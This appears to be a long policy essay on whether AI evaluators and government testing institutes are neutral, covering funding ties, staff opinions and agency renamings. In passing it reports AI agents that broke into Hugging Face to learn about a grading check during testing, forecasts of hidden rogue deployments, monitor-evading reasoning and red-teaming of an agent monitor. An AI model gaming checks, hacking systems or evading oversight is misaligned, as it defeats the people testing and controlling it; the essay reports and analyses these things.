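According to Habryka, the community had to choose between two plans about three years earlier. It could tell policymakers that AI was already advancing too quickly and press for laws to slow it down immediately, or it could ask companies and governments to promise to slow down if AI reached certain levels of danger. He thought most of the community's resources went into the second plan, and guessed the share at about 60% of its talent and funding. Under that plan, organizations such as METR and Apollo would develop the tests to show when a promise applied, while other people worked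 inside companies and governments to obtain the promises.

He had evaluated grants to both METR and Apollo, and remembered responsible scaling policies as central to the case for funding them. Karnofsky supports part of this account, writing that in 2023 he collaborated with METR to "develop and pitch" these policies while he also had a senior role at Open Philanthropy.

If Habryka is right, much of the money and talent behind the measurements came from people who already had a policy in mind, so campaigners didn't simply find a use for independent scientists' work. This damages the evaluators' neutrality more than Bass's argument does, because it doesn't depend on anyone's shares or on a secret arrangement. Even if people joined METR openly and sincerely, the testing organization would still have grown partly to serve a policy.

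One commenter in the thread thought Habryka had overstated how much effort went into the plan, since researchers at places like Redwood were working on ways to reduce the risk from misaligned AI. The commenter also thought METR and Apollo had moved well away from the plan at least a year earlier. Karnofsky objected that interest in evaluations came before conditional promises, and that tests were useful for other reasons. Habryka agreed that METR had been interested in evaluations first, but still thought much of the talent and money had arrived because of the scaling policies.

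This disagreement is also evidence against a single campaign. Habryka called the second plan a huge waste of resources and wanted people to lobby for direct limits on AI. Karnofsky thought calls for an immediate pause had fared even worse. These people know each other, share funders and read the same forum, but they want different laws, and a shared network can contain several campaigns that compete for the same people.

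Another reply to the one-network criticism is that a young field has to draw its experts from the people who cared about it early. Before about 2022, few people outside the safety community spent much time on how an AI might deceive its developers or evade their control. Anyone who refused to hire from that community would have had few experienced candidates. Similarly, doctors often choose to study a rare disease for personal reasons, and patients usually welcome their work.

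This reply explains a good deal, but Barnes's own count weakens it. If only two or three of METR's employees had done full-time technical safety work, METR didn't hire the rest for that experience. It may have hired some for general ability and others because they cared about the problem or knew someone at METR. Small nonprofits commonly hire for these reasons, but doing so can keep them recruiting from one community even when good candidates exist elsewhere. The reply also gets weaker each year as more engineers learn to test AI systems without first joining the safety community.

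### Barnes on being neutral

Barnes's two public biographies differ in emphasis. METR's *Beth Barnes* describes her as the chief executive, who oversees a technical team that designs and carries out evaluations and who previously worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. On her forum profile, Barnes calls herself an "alignment researcher" and adds that her views are not her employer's. The disclaimer is unusual for someone who founded and runs her employer, and readers will probably still take her opinions as a guide to METR's.

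When she left OpenAI, she signed an agreement that included a promise not to disparage the company. She later sold all her OpenAI shares to reduce any real or apparent conflict with METR's work. She wrote that she couldn't recall fear of financial penalties ever affecting her decisions, but that signing had probably had some effect because she wanted AI companies to be able to trust her with confidential information.

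In the same comment, Barnes listed the main pressures that she thought kept researchers, herself included, from criticizing AI companies honestly outside a small circle of trusted people. These were confidentiality agreements, the companies' informal power (for example, to collaborate less or make life harder for a critic's colleagues), and a "general desire to be researchers / neutral experts rather than an advocacy group."

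Heads of evaluation organisations rarely admit this. Barnes was describing neutrality partly as a reason for keeping quiet, whereas people normally think of it as a lack of bias. An evaluator who thinks a company is behaving badly may say nothing because an accusation would make her look like a campaigner. Her public reports could then be accurate in what they cover but still give too favourable a picture of the company, which readers would miss if they worried only that safety-minded evaluators exaggerate.

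A comment in the 2026 thread, apparently also by Barnes, describes METR's plan for influence. Part of it is to "be boring and neutral and straightforward, aim to explain not persuade". She also hoped that METR could be a counterbalance to AI companies. If politicians became much more willing to act, METR could help them make better-informed decisions.

Barnes's plan would become stealth advocacy if METR chose or timed its findings to favour one political response, but the comment doesn't propose that. Barnes described the strategy on a public forum, which stealth advocates don't usually do, and METR could follow it without distorting any results. Courts also want public trust and try to earn it by being impartial.

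She has been much blunter when speaking for herself. In *The most important graph in AI right now*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in February 2025, she said, "I am an expert telling you you should freak out." She was using her standing as an expert, which she owes largely to METR's work, to persuade the public to be alarmed. METR's reports contain nothing like this.

Elsewhere in the interview, she spoke more in METR's usual manner. She told 80,000 Hours that some of the model reasoning OpenAI had published showed signs of becoming unintelligible, with odd shorthand and ungrammatical half-sentences. She also thought AI might be heading towards reasoning well in forms people couldn't monitor. METR raised the same concern the following month when it argued for readable reasoning, but in the interview listeners also heard how worried she was.

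### Cotra after the Hugging Face investigation

Cotra described the Hugging Face attack in both an official report and a personal post within a few days, which allows a closer comparison. METR published the report on 26 August 2026, after she, Wijk and Ryan Greenblatt had studied about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), the report's main finding about motive was that the agents broke into Hugging Face to learn about a check on their answers that OpenAI never ran.

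The investigators used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help with the analysis. Platformer quotes them as saying they hadn't noticed the model lying to them, and they added that they weren't confident they would have detected it if it had.

Later the same week, Cotra published her own account on Substack, noting that the opinions were hers and not those of her employer or fellow investigators. She described five ways the evidence had surprised her. For instance, she had expected to find a few agents that broke out separately, not hundreds working together, and had assumed they broke out to steal the answers to their tasks. She also drew a conclusion that has no counterpart in METR's reports. Compared with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier, she wrote, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

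Cotra was using this figure to express an impression, since nobody can measure the distance between an ordinary case of cheating and an AI takeover. By contrast, when METR says that a model has a 50% time horizon of an hour, other researchers can repeat the test and get a different answer. A hurried reader could mistake Cotra's figure for a 50% chance of takeover, which she didn't claim.

Cotra next forecast that within six months the most advanced agents would probably be able to maintain a hidden, lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company. Some readers misunderstood this, and at least one took her to mean that a takeover might happen in that time. She added more explanation on 30 August, after readers had asked questions. The forecast is a fairly natural extension of METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which judged in May that agents couldn't yet make a rogue deployment hard to shut down.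 Unlike the 50% figure, the forecast can be checked, at least roughly, by the end of February 2027.

Cotra was worried long before she saw any of OpenAI's records. Common Dreams reports that she wrote in 2022 that unchecked AI development would probably lead to a "full-blown AI takeover", a phrase she used again four years later. In 2023 she put the chance that AI would be making most important economic and social decisions by around 2040 at roughly 50%. Someone who already expects a takeover may see the attack as a large step towards one. Another person could accept every fact in the report and see a badly secured test in which the agents tried too hard to succeed. One reader of her post suggested something like this.

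The facts were alarming enough that Cotra's earlier beliefs may not have made much difference. But METR was right to leave the takeover comparison out of the official report. This let readers who don't share her beliefs use the evidence, and anyone who wanted her opinion could read it elsewhere.

In practice, people often overlooked the distinction between Cotra's personal views and METR's. *Alone again*, an anxious essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the takeover comparison and introduces her as one of the world's leading experts and a lead investigator. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* introduces her as a METR researcher who previously led the technical AI safety programme at what is now Coefficient Giving. On the podcast, she said that the attack might be the clearest warning shot "we ever get". Her disclaimer said that METR didn't necessarily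 agree with her, but readers could still trust her more because she worked there.

### Greenblatt and Hobbhahn

Evaluators' personal writing isn't always more alarming than official statements. On 3 November 2025, Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, posted about Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027, which he thought was unlikely to come true. He also described what a timeline ending in early 2027 would look like, so that people could notice in time if Anthropic turned out to be right.

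Greenblatt describes his work as reducing risks from rogue AIs, so he shares the safety camp's concern. He still argued publicly that Anthropic expected powerful AI too soon. Giving a timeline is a good method for people with strong beliefs, because others can compare it with events and see whether his or Anthropic's was closer.

His career shows how closely METR and Redwood work together. He helped investigate the Hugging Face attack under contract to METR while he was Redwood's chief scientist, and by November 2026 METR listed him among its technical staff. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one of Redwood's had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and had found several new weaknesses. A critic could fairly say that Redwood's involvement does little to add a different point of view to these projects.

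At Apollo, the strongest warnings come from the organization itself. Marius Hobbhahn published his account of his Senate testimony on Apollo's website, as its chief executive, and Apollo introduces it as "four steps to act before models learn to hide deception". METR's Painter told the same senators that they needed reliable facts about what people had observed. METR's employees give stronger warnings than METR mainly when they speak for themselves, so someone who reads only its official reports would underestimate how worried some of them are, a mistake that readers of Apollo's website are less likely to make.

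### Cotra's invitation to the Senate

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported Senator Sanders's private briefing, where Cotra was to speak alongside Hinton and Tegmark. The expected topics included a pause in AI development.

In advance reports, The Next Web called Cotra an "independent researcher" who had investigated the Hugging Face attack, and Common Dreams called her an AI safety researcher. Neither mentioned her employer, METR. "Independent" was accurate in that she didn't work for OpenAI, but readers could easily have thought she worked for nobody and missed her years at the largest funder of AI safety work.

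The Next Web was also too generous in saying that senators would hear from three people with "no direct stake" in how Congress wrote the rules for AI. Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for a six-month pause. Cotra works for METR, which takes no fee for its assessments but would probably have more to do if Congress required outside testing. These interests are different from an AI company's interest in defending its profits, but a careful introduction would have mentioned both.

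No report described Cotra as METR's representative, so the invitation is weak evidence about METR's policy. The briefing was also closed to the public, so outsiders can't compare what Cotra planned to tell senators with METR's reports. Painter's testimony two weeks later is much better evidence of METR's policy, because he appeared as METR's president and METR published his text.

Sanders had already mentioned METR's time-horizon chart at a town hall, according to an attendee whose message a reader passed on in the comments on *AI #157*, a newsletter post on LessWrong. The reader asked whether "we", meaning people in effective altruism and AI safety, were trying to win Sanders over. Sanders could have cited the chart without METR's encouragement, and the reader offered no evidence that METR had approached him. But the question shows that some people in the community see METR's results and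 the community's politics as part of the same effort.

### Rules on what staff may say

METR's confidentiality policy protects secrets but doesn't generally ban employees from sharing personal opinions about AI risk or legislation, and employees have shared them. In the 2026 thread, Habryka, who wanted the community to lobby harder, wrote that he appreciated METR staff "calling directly for regulations" and for more awareness of the risks. He had noticed them becoming more outspoken but gave no examples, so it isn't clear whether they supported particular laws.

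Banning staff from sharing personal opinions would make METR look more neutral without changing what they believe, and it would deprive readers of useful information. For example, Cotra's post helps a sceptic judge the Hugging Face report because she was one of the investigators and describes what she already feared and which facts changed her mind.

Confidential information is a harder problem than opinion. When Cotra forecast what agents would be able to do within six months, she had recently seen OpenAI records that the public couldn't read. If her forecast rested partly on those records, it deserves more weight than an ordinary opinion, but nobody outside can check why. If it rested only on public evidence and her long-held views, her access to OpenAI gave it undue authority. METR already warns staff that a public forecast can reveal what they know. It could also ask them to say, with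 each public forecast, whether they would have made the same one from public evidence alone, unless the answer would itself reveal a secret.

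## Government testers and the duty of impartiality

Ministers choose the mission of a government tester, while charities such as METR choose their own. The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department, and its US counterpart is part of NIST, the federal measurement agency. Politicians renamed both in 2025 and removed the word "safety" from both names. The new names could mean that governments have broken with safety advocates, or that the same people are doing much the same work under a name their ministers prefer.

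### What binds a government tester

A British minister can tell the institute what to work on. In February 2025, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that he had "instructed" the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, and that he had launched a team there on the criminal misuse of AI (Kyle, 2025).

Ministers can also move the institute. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet from July 2026, explains how the prime minister broke up Kyle's old department and sent the institute to the Cabinet Office. Responsibility for AI strategy and for getting public services to use AI moved with it. The institute's testers therefore still share a department with people whose job is to promote AI.

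The institute's civil servants work under the Civil Service Code, which requires integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality. Impartiality here means serving governments of any party equally well, which includes giving ministers frank advice in private and then carrying out their decisions. Civil servants can't release official information without permission, and they can't campaign against the government's policy. In the US, the Hatch Act restricts the partisan political activity of federal employees, but neither country forbids its officials to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe.

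Suppose a scientist at Larkfield, the hypothetical testing firm, and another at a government institute both find that Brightwater's new model gives good advice on making a nerve agent. If Larkfield's contract allows it, the Larkfield scientist can publish the result and write a newspaper article demanding a ban. The government scientist can tell her minister, as forcefully as she likes, that a ban is necessary. But she can't campaign for a ban if the minister disagrees, or publish the result if he classifies it.

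These rules make it harder for a government tester to become an advocate, but they also make its silence hard to interpret. METR's silence about a bill is its own choice, but the UK institute may be silent either because its scientists have no opinion or because they argued for the bill in private and lost.

Taxpayers, rather than donors, fund government testers. UK AISI says it has £66 million a year, while the US center gets only $10 million. In six months of 2026, donors promised METR about seven times the US center's amount, though they may pay it over several years. A publicly funded tester doesn't have to worry that donors will lose interest, but it still has to justify its existence. In 2023, the British government promised to maintain the institute's funding for the rest of the decade only if the institute could show that it still needed the money.

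Government testers, like private ones, depend on AI companies for access. The UK institute began with a pledge from leading companies to give the government early access to their systems, and its founders considered borrowing staff from those companies.

### A tester without a regulator's powers

In November 2023, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* defined the institute largely by what it would not do. The institute was "not a regulator" and would not determine regulation, be responsible for decisions to release a model, or declare any system safe. A note added that "evaluation" did not mean a pass-or-fail test. Unlike a medicines regulator, which can keep a drug off the market, the institute could only tell ministers and companies what it had found.

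This is close to Pielke's science arbiter, who answers decision makers' questions and leaves the decisions to them. The government also wanted the institute to do basic research on making AI safer and to lay the foundations for international governance, so measurement was never its only role.

The institute's stated mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated could accept that mission, since a good test can also show that a model is weaker than people feared. Michelle Donelan, the minister who introduced the paper, admitted that whether some of the risks exist was contentious and polarizing. She still thought science fiction was worth taking seriously, quoting the mathematician I. J. Good, and hoped the institute would make the discussion more empirical.

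The government gave the institute four subjects to test:

- **Misuse:** whether a model could help someone commit cybercrime or obtain weapons, for example.
- **Societal impacts:** biased outputs, discrimination, invasion of privacy and damage to democracy.
- **Safeguards:** how easily an attacker could get around a system's protections or steal the model.
- **Loss of control:** whether a model could deceive its operators, copy itself or resist human attempts to intervene.

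The institute's original remit therefore included the main concerns of both AI ethics and AI safety. The government first called it the Foundation Model Taskforce, and by November 2023 it had its third name. *National Institutions for AI Safety*, written that year by the Center for AI Safety, an organization firmly on the safety side, describes the institute's purpose as unchanged throughout.

### From "Safety" to "Security"

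Kyle announced the institute's next name, "AI Security Institute", on 14 February 2025. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said the name matched what most people would expect such a body to do. He said its staff were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counted as discrimination. "They are not politicians – nor should they be," he said. "They are scientists."

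He also argued on economic grounds that businesses will use AI only if they trust it, so work on security would help Britain benefit from the technology. The tests were not a "barrier to market access".

The change removed bias from the institute's remit. The UK government's press release on the new name, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, states that the institute will not focus on bias or freedom of speech, but also quotes Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, he said in a statement to Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on", and that other parts of his department would deal with bias (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

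Kyle's account doesn't fit the founding paper, which listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the things the institute would test for. He may have been right about how its staff spent their time, but if so, the institute had neglected part of its original remit. Freedom of speech, however, was not one of the four subjects in 2023. Kyle probably denied that the institute policed speech in order to answer people who associated "AI safety" with censorship. The US commerce secretary made that association a few months later.

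The word "security" had also changed meaning. In 2023 the government defined AI security as protecting AI systems from attack, theft and leaks, and AI safety as understanding and preventing any kind of harm from AI. By those definitions, testing whether a model can help build a chemical weapon is safety work. In 2025 the government called such tests security work because the harm would threaten the nation.

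Loss of control remained a concern after the name change, although the press release mentions only weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle, the minister who took "safety" out of the name, rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" in Munich. Later in the same speech, however, he said that losing control of advanced AI, the safety camp's central concern, "would be catastrophic" and had to be avoided at all costs. The government that had put "safety" in the name was more cautious in the founding paper, which attributed this fear to "some experts".

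People who worry more about present harms criticised the changes. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, warned that dropping this focus could leave a whole range of harms unaddressed. The AI Now Institute, which is critical of the AI industry's power, objected to the government agency's closer partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory. It thought that using the most advanced AI in defence would itself create security risks.

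The same press release announced an agreement between the government and Anthropic on using AI in public services. It includes a warm quotation from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who also promises to keep working with the institute. A different unit negotiated the agreement, but the institute tests Anthropic's models, so its parent department was seeking a deal with a company that the institute was examining. The government had argued in 2023 that its evaluations would be "independent of commercial pressures". It doesn't need testing fees, but it may want investment, jobs and cheap software from the companies it tests.

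The UK government's *AI Security Institute* now describes the institute's mission as equipping governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". The table compares the three stages.

| Subject | November 2023 | February 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To minimise surprise | To give policymakers a scientific basis of evidence | To give governments a scientific understanding of the risks |
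| Bias | One of the things to test for | No longer a focus | Not among the research areas on its website |
| Loss of control | One of the four subjects | Missing from the press release, but "catastrophic" in Kyle's speech | Research on alignment, control and autonomy |
| Role in releases | No responsibility for the decision | "Not a barrier to market access" | Tests models before release and supports companies' safety decisions |

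### What the institute publishes and what it advises

In its public research, the institute mostly leaves the choice of policy to others. In June 2026, for example, it released RealityTest, a benchmark of whether AI systems disclose what they are when people ask. The tests imitate how real users ask, in speech and writing and in five languages. The results could help a legislator who wanted to make chatbots identify themselves, but UK AISI does not recommend such a law in its summary.

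The institute also privately informs policymakers in the UK and allied governments, and in mid-2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI. METR has to publish a post or testify if it wants a government to act, whereas Leung could help produce the evidence and then advise the prime minister on how to respond, without the public learning what she recommended. This arrangement is ordinary for a government scientist, but it makes the absence of proposals in the institute's papers weak evidence about its influence on policy.

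Some of the evidence is private too. When Kyle told the institute to test models from any country, he added that the government couldn't discuss the results publicly but would share them with its allies.

### The dispute over Paul Christiano

In March 2024, VentureBeat reported that employees at NIST were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to the new US AI Safety Institute, which was later renamed. Christiano had founded METR's parent organization. The employees reportedly feared that his association with effective altruism, and with longtermism, the view that the far future should be a priority, could compromise the institute's objectivity.

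The evidence for a revolt was weak. VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous sources with "direct knowledge of the situation". It did not say whether they worked at NIST, and it named nobody who had threatened to leave. One source claimed that officials had rushed the appointment. Neither Christiano nor the government had replied when the article appeared.

Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the work President Biden had ordered on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. But he also understood why NIST's scientists were apprehensive. They were used to carefully measuring things that exist, and the government was asking them to build a programme for testing hypothetical risks. This worry would remain even if someone with no connection to effective altruism got the job.

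The government went ahead with Christiano's appointment. Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute* (2024) lists him as head of AI safety among five appointments on 16 April. Another appointee was Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher who works on the ethics of technology, so the new leaders did not all come from the safety camp. In the official statement, quoted in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, the government said it needed "the top talent our nation has to offer" and that the appointees were the best in their fields.

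That reply defended Christiano's ability, which his critics had hardly questioned. He had pioneered the training method behind modern chatbots, in which people rate a model's answers. The critics worried about his impartiality, and the government could have answered them by explaining who would check his choice of tests or when he would have to stand aside. Five months after his appointment, METR sent the institute comments on its draft guidance. Anyone could comment, and nothing suggests that METR received special treatment, but a published rule about former colleagues would have helped to show that it didn't.

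Republicans and Democrats on the House science committee had raised a related concern in December 2023. They criticized NIST for not being transparent about research grants it planned to make through the institute, and complained that it hadn't announced a competitive process. One of the grants may have been intended for RAND, which has its own ties to effective altruism.

### From safety institute to innovation center

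The Trump administration initially seemed to want to keep "safety" in the AI Safety Institute's name. In late May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that a draft press release gave the renamed body largely the same responsibilities. That week, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at an awards ceremony that people wanted somewhere to go to ask, "Is this a safe model?" He added that the government was not going to regulate AI.

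On 3 June, Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. In the next sentence, he said the center would ensure AI systems met "our national security standards". In an opinion piece, Carvao (2025) called this language "somewhat contradictory". Lutnick gave no example of the institute censoring anyone, and as part of NIST it had never been a regulator.

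CAISI kept the old institute's central work. The center was to make voluntary agreements with AI developers and test their models for national security dangers, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Loss of control isn't in the list of tasks, and whether it counts as "demonstrable" is open to argument. The center was also to examine foreign AI systems, including for hidden backdoors, and to serve as the industry's main point of contact in the government.

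The US government also gave CAISI an openly political task in writing, which was to represent the US abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments." If the center publicly opposed a particular foreign law, that would count as advocacy under the definition used for private evaluators. Critics who fear that testers are quietly campaigning for regulation have mostly looked at charities rather than government testers such as CAISI.

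In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed the change as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". He was writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants government testing and so had a reason to stress what stayed the same.

### The center in 2026

The center lost two directors in 2026 and still had no permanent one in early November. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, and then replaced him with Chris Fall while Burns was still settling in. A department official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that officials removed Burns after the White House realized he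 had worked for Anthropic.

Burns, like Christiano, faced objections because of his professional background. People might have worried that he would favour Anthropic, his former employer, that he shared its fears about AI, or that he came from a company the White House disliked. It is unclear from the reported explanation which of these mattered. A rule barring him from testing Anthropic's models would have addressed only the first concern.

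Fall led the center for about three months before resigning in July. Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would also run the center. Raman had taken over NIST only three weeks earlier.

The center had also stopped publishing its evaluations of AI models. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a June order from administration officials, including the national cyber director, who were moving the work into a classified process. The Standing is a small outlet, and its account of the order needs better confirmation, but the halt itself is better established. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, from November, says that Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. According to CBS News' *White House framework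 for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House also withheld its new framework for testing advanced models after finishing it in August.

In the autumn, the center got its third name in 18 months. President Trump had started calling AI "super intelligence", and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST also retitled older web pages, so NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) is dated nine years before the president adopted the term.

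Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some people hoped this would bring the center more influence and money, while others feared the White House would soften or suppress the center's findings to please the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal research group, thought the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that called for secrecy, at the expense of privacy and civil rights. A new Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, coordinates federal policy on AI and reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

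AP's statement that the center has stopped publishing its research is slightly too broad. NIST has since announced the center's guidance on preparing for incidents while companies train and evaluate models, which is when the attack on Hugging Face happened. The center also helped Scale AI make DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 leading models on it. Models often recognized that a question might be dangerous and answered it anyway. But Scale, not the center, published these results, and a company can stop publishing whenever it likes.

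### The European AI Office

The European AI Office has powers that the British and American testers lack. It is part of the European Commission and helps enforce the EU's AI Act, which requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable general-purpose models. The office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to require it to restrict or withdraw a model.

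The office's tests are more like an audit than most evaluations, because a company that refuses access is breaking the law. But the office's testers work for the organization that imposes the fines. A company has less reason to volunteer an embarrassing fact to an official who could use it against the company, and a tester may be pressured to find evidence for a case that colleagues have already begun. The UK institute probably gets some of its cooperation because it can't punish anyone. In the EU, companies can challenge a penalty in court, which gives outsiders another chance to examine the evidence.

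The code of practice that accompanies the Act lists loss of control as a risk, alongside cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The office, which pays METR for advice on loss of control, is therefore applying a rule when it tests for this risk. Its officials don't have to share the safety camp's beliefs to do so, although people who hold those beliefs helped put the subject on the agenda.

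### New names and old work

The UK's AI Security Institute still studies the safety camp's favourite subjects, which suggests that the new names did not mark a break with that camp. Its publications include work on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) in June 2025, on control in December 2025 and on alignment in May 2026. The institute studies whether AI could copy itself or evade attempts to control it, and has more than £15 million to give to outside researchers. It also funds METR, which is part of the safety network.

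Many of the people stayed as well. Ian Hogarth, who had led the taskforce, was still the institute's chair in mid-2026. In April 2023, shortly before the government appointed him, he published an essay in the Financial Times warning of a race to build "God-like AI". When the institute's name changed in 2025, he said its focus had been on security "from the start". Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its advisers included Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent scientists warning about loss of control.

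There are also signs of real change. Adam Beaumont, the interim director in 2026, came from the intelligence agency GCHQ, and the team on criminal misuse works with the interior ministry. People with such backgrounds may care more about hostile states and criminals than about models with goals of their own. The institute doesn't say in its description of itself how many staff work on each kind of threat, so outsiders can't tell whether the balance has shifted.

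The institute dropped bias, which was an AI ethics subject. Its choice of risks has therefore moved closer to the safety camp's since 2023, even though its name now sounds further from that camp. This is evidence that the two share concerns and, through the institute's people and grants, a network, but it doesn't show that they share a campaign. The institute's civil servants couldn't openly join one anyway.

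The US case is less clear. The changes of name are weak evidence of a change in role, since NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* opens with the same description of the center's role as in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". Tests for chemical and cyber dangers have continued under three names and two presidents. The consortium of outside organizations that works with NIST dropped "safety" from its name in May 2026 and, as The National (2026) reports, turned towards innovation and adoption, but its groups still study how to measure and evaluate AI.

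The center has changed more in its leadership and its relationship with the public. The government appointed Christiano in 2024 despite objections to his ties. In 2026 it removed Burns, reportedly because of his ties. It has also stopped publishing the evaluations that outsiders could use to judge whether the center's work was impartial. The staff may be as careful as ever, but the critics cited by AP can't tell, because they can't see the results or the framework for producing them.
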